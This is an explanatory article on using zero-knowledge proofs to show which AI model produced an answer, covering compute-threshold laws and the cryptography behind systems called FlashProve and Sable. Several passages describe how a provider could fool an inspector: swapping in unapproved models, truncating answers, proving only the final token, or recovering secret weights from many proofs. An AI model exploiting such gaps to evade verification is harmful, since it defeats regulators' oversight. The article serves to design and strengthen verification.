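# Zero-knowledge proofs of AI inference as evidence for compute regulation

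## What regulators want to verify, and what a zero-knowledge proof is

A zero-knowledge proof of inference is cryptographic evidence that a particular AI model produced a particular answer. The company running the model makes the proof, and whoever checks it learns that the claim is true but nothing about the numbers inside the model, which the company often keeps secret. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in 1985, but for decades the proofs were far too slow for computations as large as those of a modern language model. That has begun to change. Governments could use these proofs because several of them regulate AI by the computing power that goes into it and depend heavily on what companies report.

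A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers called *weights*. Training adjusts the weights over and over until the model predicts text well. *Inference* is running the trained model on an input to get an output. Text goes in and comes out as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and the model produces its answer one token at a time. Training and inference both consist of enormous amounts of simple arithmetic, measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and "compute" means computing power in general.

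### Why governments regulate compute

Regulators have little control over software, which is easy to copy, or research ideas, which spread through papers. Chips are easier to control because they are physical and expensive, only a few firms can design and make the best ones, and training a leading model takes thousands of them for weeks or months. For some years, the amount of training compute was also a fair guide to how capable a model would be. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes the world lawmakers had in mind, in which a few large laboratories ran a few very long computations whose results defined the frontier. The law they wrote imposes duties on a developer when the number of operations used to train a model exceeds a threshold.

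The approach is also attractive because many developers rent their chips. Ansari recounts a proposal by Egan and Heim that the United States require cloud companies to identify customers who rent compute for advanced AI, much as banks must identify theirs. Heim and colleagues later proposed that cloud companies also keep records, verify claims and help enforce the rules.

An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second at realistic efficiency. Ten thousand of them would take about a month to reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold and about ten months to reach the 10^26 threshold.

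| Instrument | Training compute that triggers it | Status in late 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10^25 FLOP | In force | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revoked in January 2025 | Report training runs and safety-test results to the federal government |
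| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 FLOP | In force since January 2026 | Publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it |

Britain has only a non-statutory code, which Ansari describes as working around comparable benchmarks.

Crossing a threshold of this kind triggers regulation but does not establish that a model is dangerous. Under the EU Act, a model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below the threshold. SB 53 also counts the compute the developer spends on later fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model.

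The count comes from the company. An EU provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) write more generally in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that enforcement relies on self-reporting because nobody has a technical means of verifying training.

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can also demand documents. If the documents don't settle the matter, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. The Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable as adopted, these enforcement powers apply from 2 August 2026. California's law has no equivalent inspectorate,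 but the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

Even an EU evaluation, though, covers only the copy of the model that the provider gives evaluators access to. It does not establish that the provider later serves the same model to the public.

### The move from training to inference

Ansari surveyed the EU Act, the revoked American order and the British code, and found that all three use training compute to trigger obligations and none attaches an obligation to inference. SB 53, which his survey leaves out, uses the same kind of trigger. An EU provider must still manage risk and report incidents after it puts a model on the market. But none of these regimes has a threshold that counts the compute a model uses when it runs, and none requires a provider to show which model is answering.

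This matters more than it did a few years ago because developers can now add substantial capability after training ends. Ansari describes three routes. A provider can let a model reason for longer, or sample many answers and keep the best. It can a give a modest model tools and lasting memory, making it an effective agent. Developers can also compress capable models to run on consumer hardware, where rules for data centres don't apply. As an example of the first route, Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that makes up the difference at inference. He gives no measurement of a particular model for these figures, but they show how a model could have the same capability with training compute at a tenth of the EU threshold.

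Ansari rejects the claim that training compute determines capability at the frontier, but he would still keep the thresholds as a first screen for deciding which developers deserve attention. On that view, a regulator needs something further for the period after training. It will look quite different from a threshold, because a training run is one long computation with one responsible developer, while inference happens in very small pieces. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion weights, of which, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), about 17 billion are used to produce any one token. At the usual rule of thumb of two FLOP per active weight per token, a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 3.5 × 10^13 FLOP. A provider would have to serve nearly 300 billion such requests to match the EU's training threshold.

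The company that serves those requests may also not be the one that trained the model, and it may have reasons to mislead. Ansari lists deployers lying about which model they are running among the threats that appear only at this stage. He rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on inference and found that some commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. But an inspector cannot start by assuming that the deployer will cooperate, and Ansari says this readiness holds only if it does and if users have limited skill.

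An outside evaluation of an AI model may no longer hold if the provider later modifies the model, and at present neither auditors nor users have a good way to tell whether this has happened. In May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers to discuss how outsiders could obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems. According to the organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), one application that drew considerable attention was proving which version of a model is running.

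### The approved list

Suppose a regulator keeps a list of approved models, each of which has undergone the tests the regulator requires. A provider may serve only models on the list, and an inspector has to check that it complies. She may send the provider prompts, keep the answers, and ask for evidence about them, but she may not see the model's weights.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, but there are good reasons for it. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run the model without the provider's safeguards, or sell it. An inspection agency that held copies of every leading model would be an attractive target for thieves and foreign intelligence services. If the inspector works for another state, perhaps under a treaty, the provider's own government would probably forbid it from handing over the weights.

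The provider in this case could cheat in several ways. It could charge for the approved model but answer with a smaller, cheaper one, or serve a version it has fine-tuned since the tests, perhaps one that refuses fewer requests. It could also keep a stronger, unapproved model for favoured customers. The inspector cannot rely on reading the answers to catch any of this. In the post announcing its own system, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), the AI company Anthropic notes that even good answers do not reliably show where they came from. Someone other than the provider could also be responsible. A routing service that passes requests along might swap models to save money, or an intruder might alter the text on its way to the user.

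### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The inspector first needs a way to refer precisely to a secret model, and a *commitment* provides one. Suppose a man claims he can predict the score of Saturday's match but does not want to influence the betting. On Thursday he writes down his prediction, seals it in an envelope and gives the envelope to a friend. The friend cannot read the prediction, a property cryptographers call *hiding*, and the man can no longer change it, which they call *binding*.

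The digital version replaces the envelope with a short value computed from the data. A provider feeds its weights *W* and a secret random number *r* into a public function and publishes the result, *c* = Com(*W*, *r*). Changing even one weight would give a different *c*, and as far as anyone knows, no feasible amount of computing could find a second set of weights that gives the same *c*. Without the random number, someone who suspected that the provider was using a particular public model could check by running that model's weights through the function and comparing the result with *c*. In the running example, the regulator's list can be a list of commitments, one for each approved model.

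The provider will never open this envelope, but it can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince the inspector of a fact about the contents. The party that makes the proof is the *prover*, here the provider, and the party that checks it is the *verifier*, here the inspector.

A well-known puzzle shows how a zero-knowledge proof is possible. Ana has two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green. Ben is colour-blind and suspects that they are the same. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ana then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess and would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row would be less than one in a million. After twenty correct answers, Ben is convinced that the balls differ, but he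 has not learned which one is red.

The puzzle contains the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof:

- *Completeness*: if the statement is true and both parties follow the procedure, the verifier accepts. Ana, who sees colours, always passes.
- *Soundness*: if the statement is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept except with negligible probability. Twenty rounds bring Ben's risk down to 1 in 2^20, and designers of practical systems commonly aim for something nearer 1 in 2^100 or less.
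- *Zero knowledge*: the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. The test for this is whether he could have produced the whole exchange by himself. Ben could, since he already knew each time whether he had swapped the balls, so Ana's answers told him nothing new about their colours.

For a language model, let *x* be the prompt, *y* the answer and *F* the stated procedure for running the model, including how it rounds numbers and picks each next token. The provider proves the statement "I know weights *W* and a random number *r* such that *c* = Com(*W*, *r*) and *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*)." The inspector holds *c*, *x*, *y* and a description of *F*, but never sees *W* or *r*. The words "I know" are meant literally. Cryptographers usually require a stronger form of soundness, *knowledge soundness*, under which a prover who convinces the verifier must possess weights that fit, and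 it is not enough that such weights exist.

Modern systems replace the exchange of questions and answers with a single file, which the verifier checks with a program. Anthropic's prototype FlashProve works this way. Its developers proved completeness, soundness and zero knowledge for its protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

A zero-knowledge proof hides only the secret part of the statement. The inspector will normally see the prompt and the answer, and she may well learn the model's architecture, which is the layout of its calculation without the numbers. Designs differ in what they keep secret. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a model's calculation layer by layer, hides the weights and all intermediate results from the verifier and any outside auditor, and can hide the user's prompt from them too. The provider still has to read the prompt to answer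 it, so a proof of inference gives users no privacy from the provider.

### Four kinds of claim

The inspector's rule was that a provider may serve only approved models. Checking that a single answer came from an approved model is a separate task from checking that the provider serves no unapproved ones, and other rules about AI depend on different facts. What a regulator may want to know can be sorted into four claims, according to what would make each one true.

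An *identity claim* is the claim that a given answer to a given prompt came from a model with a given set of weights. Rules that require testing before release depend on such claims, because the power to block a release means little if nobody can tell whether the model now answering customers is the one that passed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such a rule for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, and regulators could block a release.

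An *exclusivity claim* is a claim that only approved models or workloads ran on a set of chips over a given period, so a single exception makes it false. The approved-list rule is an example. Similarly, one goal of the design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is that only whitelisted models and the software built around them are deployed, and only for uses that are not forbidden. An exclusivity claim can also be about a type of workload rather than particular models. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, Amodo gives the example of a claim that certain compute is being used only for inference and not for training, which two rival states might want to establish about each other's data centres.

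A *quantity claim* states that no more than a given amount of compute was used. For example, a developer might claim that its model falls below 10^25 FLOP, and so outside the EU's presumption. Newer proposals would apply limits to a company's whole stock of chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute, and that an independent auditor verify the disclosures. In its worked example, a company spends 64% of its compute on research to make models more capable. The plan would shift much of that compute to serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process of AI improving AI, by about a year. The cap is a share of chip time rather than a number of FLOP, and the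 proposal's website uses GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour) as the unit. Each entry in a company's log also records the type of work, so a verifier would have to confirm both the total hours and these labels.

A *conduct claim* is that a model is safe enough and is used lawfully. Someone has to decide what counts as safe enough before this can be checked. The other three claims concern what ran, where and how much, so two competent engineers with full access to the records should agree on the answer. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and keep to it. Amodei's outline would go further. According to Diario TI, he prefers to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and he would let a qualified agency set the thresholds. He proposes no values for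 them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), doubts that written risk assessments would bind a company that wanted to game them, and cites Anthropic, which wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate safety policy.

### Who has proposed proofs for regulators

Before the current laws existed, researchers already wanted claims about AI development to be checkable. Amodo traces the field to a 2020 paper, published a month before GPT-3, in which researchers from companies, universities and think tanks called for applying expertise in cryptography, computer security and hardware to the problem. Zero-knowledge proofs entered the discussion through model testing. South and colleagues (2024) observed that when a company keeps its weights private, outsiders cannot verify its scientific results or its marketing, and proposed that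 companies prove their models' evaluation scores cryptographically. The proofs were meant for anyone who had to rely on a published score.

As zero-knowledge proofs improved, researchers began to consider how governments could use them. Peigné and colleagues argue that international agreements on powerful technologies have historically depended on technical verification and are mere declarations without it. They want proofs to cover training as well. The *System overview* treats zero-knowledge proofs as "plan B", for use if they mature and become the better choice. Its main plan is for inspectors to examine sampled records inside sealed facilities with no outside connection. An article in Lawfare emphasises confidential computing, in which specialised chips certify the software they run, and argues that an approach already piloted by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit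 OpenMined could work at scale today.

Anthropic, a company that such a rule would bind, made the proposal closest to the running case. It had publicly committed to building a prototype of "provable inference", and it released FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists four uses that the company suggests. Evaluators could confirm that the model they test is the one offered to the public, operators could detect a compromised server, and researchers could show that a safety analysis used a specific model. The proofs could also support regulators who require providers to serve only approved models. PYMNTS quotes Anthropic as saying that such proofs "could contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements".

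In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development. People mean different things by "pacing". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) uses it to mean that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that third parties confirm this. Larsen and Dean would pace development by capping a share of compute. A regulator would need a conduct claim to enforce Amodei's definition and a quantity claim to enforce the cap, so an engineer cannot tell from the term "pacing requirement" alone what to prove. Amodei himself calls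 human evaluators with employee-like access inside each company the key step for verifying any pacing commitment.

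## How a proof of one AI answer is made and checked

The inspector has sent the provider a prompt and received an answer, and she wants evidence that a model on the approved list produced it. The provider rewrites the model in whole-number arithmetic and commits to the rewritten weights, which it only has to do once. For each answer, it runs the model, proves that every layer was calculated correctly, joins those proofs into one file and sends it to the inspector. Her software checks the file against the commitment on her list.

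FlashProve follows this procedure for a model with 400 billion weights. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, a company that specialises in such proofs. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) details the mathematics of a similar system from the company MoonMath.ai. Unlike FlashProve, that system does not hide the weights, so for now it suits only models whose weights are already public.

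### The statement

The provider sets out to prove that it knows weights *W* which match the commitment *c* and which, under procedure *F*, turn the prompt *x* into the answer *y*. Cryptographers write such a claim as a relation, which pairs each public statement with secret data that would make it true. They call the secret data the *witness*. With *r* again standing for the commitment's random number, the relation is

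*R* = { ((*c*, *x*, *y*), (*W*, *r*)) : *c* = Com(*W*, *r*) and *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*) }.

The proof shows that the committed weights produce this answer from this input, whichever machine first wrote it. If a model that uses less compute happened to produce exactly the same text, the statement would still be true and the inspector would be no worse off.

How much the statement covers depends on *F*. A language model's calculation ends with a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a further rule has to turn the scores into a token. *Greedy* decoding takes the token with the highest score, while *sampling* draws one at random, with better-scoring tokens more likely. If the model samples, *F* has to pin down the random draw as well, or the provider could keep drawing until it liked the result. In Sable, the client contributes a random number to the statement. The software hashes this number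 together with the commitment, the prompt and the decoding settings, and uses the result as the seed for every draw. (A hash function turns data of any length into a short value that nobody can predict without computing it.)

Sable's relation also requires the last token of an answer to be an end-of-reply marker, unless the answer has reached its maximum length, and forbids such markers any earlier. Solberg points out that without this rule, any opening part of a valid answer would also count as valid. A provider under test could then cut off an answer about nerve agents just before the dangerous part and still prove the shortened answer valid.

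### Rewriting the model in whole numbers

Models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the result depends on the order of the operations. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. On AI chips, the order varies with the software and the number of requests being processed together. A tiny difference can change which token is chosen, and that token affects every later one. The same weights and prompt could then give two different answers, and "*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*)" would have no definite meaning.

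To get around this, the provider replaces each number with a whole number and a scale. At a scale of 1/128, for example, a weight of 0.37 becomes 47. In Sable, the weights and the values they multiply are whole numbers from −127 to 127, and each column of weights has its own scale. The software adds up the products before applying the scales, so every sum is exact, and then rounds the result by a fixed rule. FlashProve starts from a version of Llama 4 Maverick that a third party had already compressed to 4-bit weights. The whole-number model sometimes produces different tokens from the original, so a provider that wants to prove its answers has to serve the whole-number model.

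Proof systems also need numbers that stay within a fixed range, so they work with remainders after division by a prime number *p*, as a clock face does with 12. The numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 form a *finite field*, in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division (except by zero) are exact. Sable uses *p* = 2^31 − 2^24 + 1, or about 2.1 billion, and FlashProve uses a 64-bit prime whose field cryptographers call Goldilocks.

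Using remainders could let a prover cheat. If *p* were 47, a prover could put 3 in place of 50, because both leave the remainder 3. Solberg prevents this by working out the largest value each step can reach and keeping all of these values below *p*. For example, a sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit numbers stays below 2^29. This is slow, careful work for the designer, but the small prime makes the prover much faster because each number fits into a single machine word.

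### Committing and running

The provider now publishes a commitment to the converted weights. Unlike the sealed envelope in the earlier example, this commitment must let the provider repeatedly prove single values calculated from the weights without revealing the weights themselves.

When a request arrives, the provider runs the converted model to generate the answer. To make the proof, it can then feed the prompt and the finished answer through the model in one pass, instead of a separate pass for every token. This produces the same scores as generating the answer one token at a time, because the scores at each position depend only on the tokens before it.

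The proof has to account for every intermediate value in that pass, which together make up the *trace*. For a sequence of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights, Solberg puts the trace at about 6 × 10^11 numbers. That is too many to fit in the memory of the graphics chip or the computer around it, so Sable works through the model one layer at a time and recalculates values it would otherwise have to store. The witness includes both the trace and the weights.

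### Checking a matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. A layer multiplies a matrix *A* of values from the previous layer by a matrix *B* of weights. An inspector with both matrices could repeat the multiplication, but that would take her about as much work as it took the provider. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a test that takes much less computation.

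Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The prover claims that the product *P* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks a test vector *v*, say (1, 2), and multiplies both sides by it:

- *B* × *v* = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23), and *A* × (17, 23) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143).
- *P* × *v* = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143).

The two sides agree. If the prover changes the 50 to 51, the second line becomes (63, 145) and the check fails.

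If the claimed product is false, the difference *D* = *P* − *AB* has at least one nonzero entry. For the check to pass, the row of *D* containing that entry must give zero when multiplied by *v*. For any fixed choice of the other entries of *v*, exactly one value of the entry that multiplies the nonzero one gives zero. If the verifier draws the entries of *v* at random from a field of *p* elements, a false product therefore passes with probability at most 1/*p*. In the example, *D* is zero except for a 1 in the bottom right corner, so the false product passes only when the second entry of *v* is 0, which has probability exactly 1/*p*.

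With Sable's prime, this chance would be about one in two billion, which is too high when a prover can try many times. Sable therefore draws the random numbers for its checks from a larger field, built on the same prime, that has about 2^124 elements.

The verifier must keep *v* secret until the prover has committed to the product. A prover who knew that *v* would be (1, 2) could change the bottom row to (45, 49) and still pass the check, because 45 + 98 is also 143.

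Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices the ordinary way takes *n*^3 multiplications, while Freivalds' check takes 3*n*^2. When *n* is 5,120, the width of Qwen2.5-32B, that is about 134 billion multiplications against 79 million. But the verifier still has to read *A* and *B* in full. The inspector isn't allowed to see *B*, so she needs a method that replaces the matrices with a few single values.

### The sum-check protocol

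Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published such a method in 1992. It lets a prover convince a verifier that a long sum has a stated total. Every entry of a matrix product is such a sum. The 50 in the example, for instance, is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8.

The prover and verifier first turn each pair of numbers into a straight line. Let *a*(*X*) = 3 + *X*, which is 3 when *X* = 0 and 4 when *X* = 1. Similarly, let *b*(*X*) = 6 + 2*X*, which is 6 and then 8. Their product is *g*(*X*) = 18 + 12*X* + 2*X*^2, and the claim becomes *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 50. The exchange then goes as follows:

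1. The prover sends the polynomial *g*.
2. The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 18 + 32 = 50.
3. She picks a random number, say 5, and calculates *g*(5) = 128.
4. She obtains *a*(5) = 8 and *b*(5) = 16, and checks that 8 × 16 = 128.

A prover who claims that the total is 51 has to send a different polynomial, because the true one adds up to 50. It might send 18 + 13*X* + 2*X*^2, whose values at 0 and 1 are 18 and 33, which add up to 51. But at *X* = 5 this polynomial gives 133, while the two lines give 128. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at two points at most, so the false claim passes the check with probability at most 2/*p*.

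A sum of 2^*n* terms needs *n* variables and *n* rounds. In each round the verifier sends one random number, which halves the number of terms left to check. If the polynomial has degree at most *d* in each variable, a false total passes with probability at most *nd* divided by the size of the field. An entry that sums 5,120 products, padded to 8,192 = 2^13, takes 13 rounds. In Sable's field of 2^124 elements, the chance that a false total passes is below 1 in 2^119.

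The verifier doesn't have to do this for every entry. The lines *a* and *b* are small cases of a *multilinear extension*, the unique polynomial with degree at most one in each variable that matches a given table of numbers wherever the variables are all 0 or 1. Unlike the table, the polynomial also has values at other points. Write *A*′, *B*′ and *P*′ for the extensions of the three matrices. The verifier picks a random point (*s*, *t*) and asks for *P*′(*s*, *t*). This is a weighted mixture of all the entries of *P*, so an error in any of them almost certainly changes it, for the same reason that Freivalds' test works. If the product is correct, then

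*P*′(*s*, *t*) = Σ *A*′(*s*, *k*) × *B*′(*k*, *t*),

where the sum runs over the columns *k* of *A*. The prover and verifier run a sum-check on this one sum, and at the end only two numbers remain to be established, a value of *A*′ and a value of *B*′. The prover supplies both, but the verifier cannot simply accept them. The value of *A*′ depends on the output of the previous step of the model, which needs a proof of its own, and the value of *B*′ has to match the committed weights.

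### Steps that are not additions or multiplications

a16z crypto's *Approaching the ‘lookup singularity’* explains that these proof systems first translate a calculation into additions and multiplications, their only basic operations. A language model also needs other operations. *Softmax* uses exponentials to turn a row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, which determine how much each earlier token counts. *Activation functions* apply a nonlinear change to the values between matrix products, because without them several layers would be equivalent to a single multiplication. The model also has to round, take square roots and divide.

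The usual solution is a *lookup table*. The designer calculates every permitted input-output pair in advance, and the prover shows that every pair it used appears in the table. Sable's table for softmax gives an exponential, rounded to a whole number, for each input from 0 to 2^23 − 1.

Ulrich Haböck's LogUp method, which Sable uses, proves many lookups together. The prover first combines each pair into one number by means of a random multiplier. Suppose the entries of a small table become 2, 5 and 7, and the model used 5, 5 and 2. The prover commits to how often it used each entry, and the verifier chooses a random *Z* and checks that

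1/(*Z* − 5) + 1/(*Z* − 5) + 1/(*Z* − 2) = 1/(*Z* − 2) + 2/(*Z* − 5) + 0/(*Z* − 7).

If the model had used a 6, which is not in the table, the left side would contain 1/(*Z* − 6) and no term on the right could cancel it, so the two sides would differ for almost every *Z*. The sums are long, but the prover can prove their values with further sum-checks.

In a field of remainders, *p* copies of the forbidden term add up to *p*/(*Z* − 6), which is zero, so a prover could hide an illegal value by looking it up *p* times. The run of 16,384 tokens needs about 7 × 10^11 lookups, hundreds of times *p*. Sable therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most 2^30, which is less than *p*, and proves each group's sum against its own set of counts.

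Rounding works in a similar way. Suppose the prover claims that 50 divided by 8 rounds to 6. The verifier requires that 50 + 4 − 8 × 6, which is 6, be in a table of the numbers from 0 to 7. Answers of 7 and 5 would give −2 and 14, neither of which is in the table.

The prover can also use lookup tables to prove which number in a list is the largest. Sable's softmax proof requires this because it subtracts every score from the highest one. The prover names a maximum and shows that it equals one of the scores. The exponential table has no negative inputs, so if any score were above the claimed maximum, its lookup would fail. The same method can prove that a token was chosen greedily, since the chosen token's score minus any other score must not be negative.

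### Joining the layers

Proving each layer correct doesn't prove the whole answer if the prover can change the values passed between layers. The prover could run layer 12 on values computed from the inspector's prompt, run layer 13 on something other than layer 12's output, and still prove that each layer ran correctly.

In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum found a way to prevent this, now called GKR after their initials. The verifier starts with a claim about the model's final scores. A sum-check reduces this to one claim about the last layer's weights and another about the values that entered that layer. Those values are the output of the layer before, so the next sum-check starts from the second claim. This continues back through every layer (64 in Qwen2.5-32B) to the tokens of the prompt, which the verifier already has. Sable passes over the model twice because the proof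 works through the layers in the opposite order from the model.

A system can also prove each layer separately, as NanoZK does. The proofs for two neighbouring layers must then refer to the same commitment to the values that pass between them.

Another way to join proofs is *recursion*. Checking a proof is a calculation, so a prover can make a second proof that a checking program accepted the first. One short proof can then replace many long ones. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) builds a framework on this idea. Solberg intends to add recursion to Sable, whose proofs are still too large to send with every answer, and has built the first component. Much of the work is hashing, because checking one proof of 4,096 tokens takes 4.2 million hash operations, all of which the second proof would have to cover.

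### Proving a value without revealing the weights

After each layer, the verifier has a claimed value of *B*′ at a random point. A *polynomial commitment* lets the prover show that this value is correct for the committed weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes two main kinds. One calculates the commitment from millions of points on an elliptic curve, and the other uses error-correcting codes and hash functions. FlashProve and Sable use the second kind.

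The prover treats a list of *N* weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and calculates the polynomial's value at 2*N* points. This is a Reed–Solomon code, which CD players also use to read scratched discs. Two different polynomials with *N* coefficients agree at fewer than *N* points, so changing a single weight changes more than half of the 2*N* values.

Next, the prover hashes each value, hashes the results in pairs, and keeps pairing and hashing until one hash is left. The hashes form a *Merkle tree*, and the last one, called the root, commits the prover to the entire list. To reveal one value among 16 million, the prover sends that value and about two dozen hashes that connect it to the root.

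The prover can then establish a value of the extension by *folding* the list, which uses random numbers to combine pairs of entries. If the weights are 3, 4, 6 and 8 and the first random number is 5, the pair 3 and 4 becomes (1 − 5) × 3 + 5 × 4 = 8, and the pair 6 and 8 becomes 16. These are the values *a*(5) and *b*(5) from the sum-check example. If the second random number is 2, then 8 and 16 become (1 − 2) × 8 + 2 × 16 = 24, which is the value of the list's multilinear extension at the point (5, 2). The verifier obtains this value without needing the four weights. In practice, she wants the value at a point fixed by an earlier sum-check, so the prover runs another sum-check alongside the folding to connect the two points.

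The verifier still has to check that the prover folded honestly. After each fold, the prover commits to the encoding of the shorter list, and each entry in that encoding depends on only two entries in the longer list's encoding. The verifier checks randomly chosen positions (153 in Sable). Encodings of different lists differ in many positions, so she is very likely to detect a false fold.

Each of these spot checks reveals a little of the encoded weights. Solberg calculates that a client who collected about 19,000 Sable proofs could recover every weight of a secret model by solving linear equations. To prevent this, a system has to add random values to the committed lists and mask the messages of the sum-checks. FlashProve's commitment hides the weights, but only for a limited number of proofs. Solberg puts the limit at 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 requests per batch,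 after which the provider has to make a new commitment.

### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

In each of these checks, the verifier chooses random numbers and sends them to the prover. An inspector could do this live, but nobody else could rely on the result, because she might have told the prover the numbers in advance. The provider would also have to stay online and answer every round for every inspector.

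Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published the standard remedy in 1986. The prover applies a hash function to the statement and everything it has written so far, and uses the output as the verifier's next random number. It then writes its reply, hashes again to get the next one, and so on. A single Sable proof contains about a million of these numbers. Anyone who has the file can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the prover did not choose the numbers itself.

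The prover must fix the product before it learns the test vector. The prover that changed the bottom row to (45, 49) could cheat because it knew the vector first. Fiat–Shamir derives the test vector from a hash of the product, so a prover that alters the product to suit the vector gets a different vector. The method protects only what goes into the hash, so the designer must include the whole statement.

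A live verifier who catches a false proof can refuse to deal with the prover again, but with Fiat–Shamir the prover can fail in private as often as it likes, changing some detail each time to get new questions. If each attempt succeeds with probability ε, a prover that computes *Q* hashes succeeds with probability at most about *Q*ε, so designers must make ε extremely small. For Sable, ε is 2^−103, including the effect of a built-in puzzle that adds computation to every attempt. A cheat who computed 2^60 hashes would have about a 1 in 2^43 chance of success.

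The file therefore contains everything the inspector's software needs to check the proof. The software first compares the commitment with the one on the approved list. It then regenerates the random numbers by hashing, tests every sum-check message against the one before, and checks the revealed values against the roots of the Merkle trees. It accepts the proof only if all these checks pass.

### FlashProve in use

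| | Once per model | For each request |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider does | Converts the model and commits to its weights | Runs the converted model and makes a proof |
| What the inspector receives | A commitment of 6.5 MB | The answer and a proof of about 19 MB |
| What stays secret | The weights and the commitment's random values | The intermediate values of the calculation |

The inspector already has the prompt and doesn't need the weights or a graphics chip to check the proof. The commitment is tiny compared with the model, whose 400 billion weights take up about 200 GB at 4 bits each.

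FlashProve is a *zkSNARK*, a zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. "Non-interactive" means the proof is a single file. "Succinct" means checking the proof takes little computation compared with the calculation behind it. Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) lists this property alongside completeness, soundness and zero knowledge.

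According to Solberg, FlashProve uses *interactive oracle proofs*, in which the prover's messages are long tables and the verifier reads only a few entries. Reed–Solomon codes ensure that a few entries are enough, Merkle trees fix the tables before the verifier reads them, and lookup tables handle the steps that are not additions or multiplications.

The prover is designed for mixture-of-experts models, which divide much of each layer into parts called experts and use only some of them for any one token. It does the calculations only for the weights that a token uses, and it loads those weights in segments about the size of a layer. The statement also has to cover the choice of experts, or a prover could pick whichever ones suited it. In Sable's version for these models, *F* includes the rule that selects the experts with the highest scores and the rule for breaking ties.

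Help Net Security reports that the release contains two verifiers, a fast C++ program for everyday use and a much slower one written in Lean. The Lean verifier has been proved in Lean to accept only statements covered by the soundness theorem. Both verifiers gave the same result on every test proof. An inspector could use the C++ program routinely and recheck the proof with the Lean verifier if a provider disputed the result.

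She would also have to choose what each proof covers. FlashProve works on a window of up to 1,024 tokens, and by default it proves only that the last token is the model's greedy choice given the earlier ones, which count as input. A provider could therefore let an unapproved model write nearly the whole answer and use the approved model only for the final token, and the proof would still be valid.

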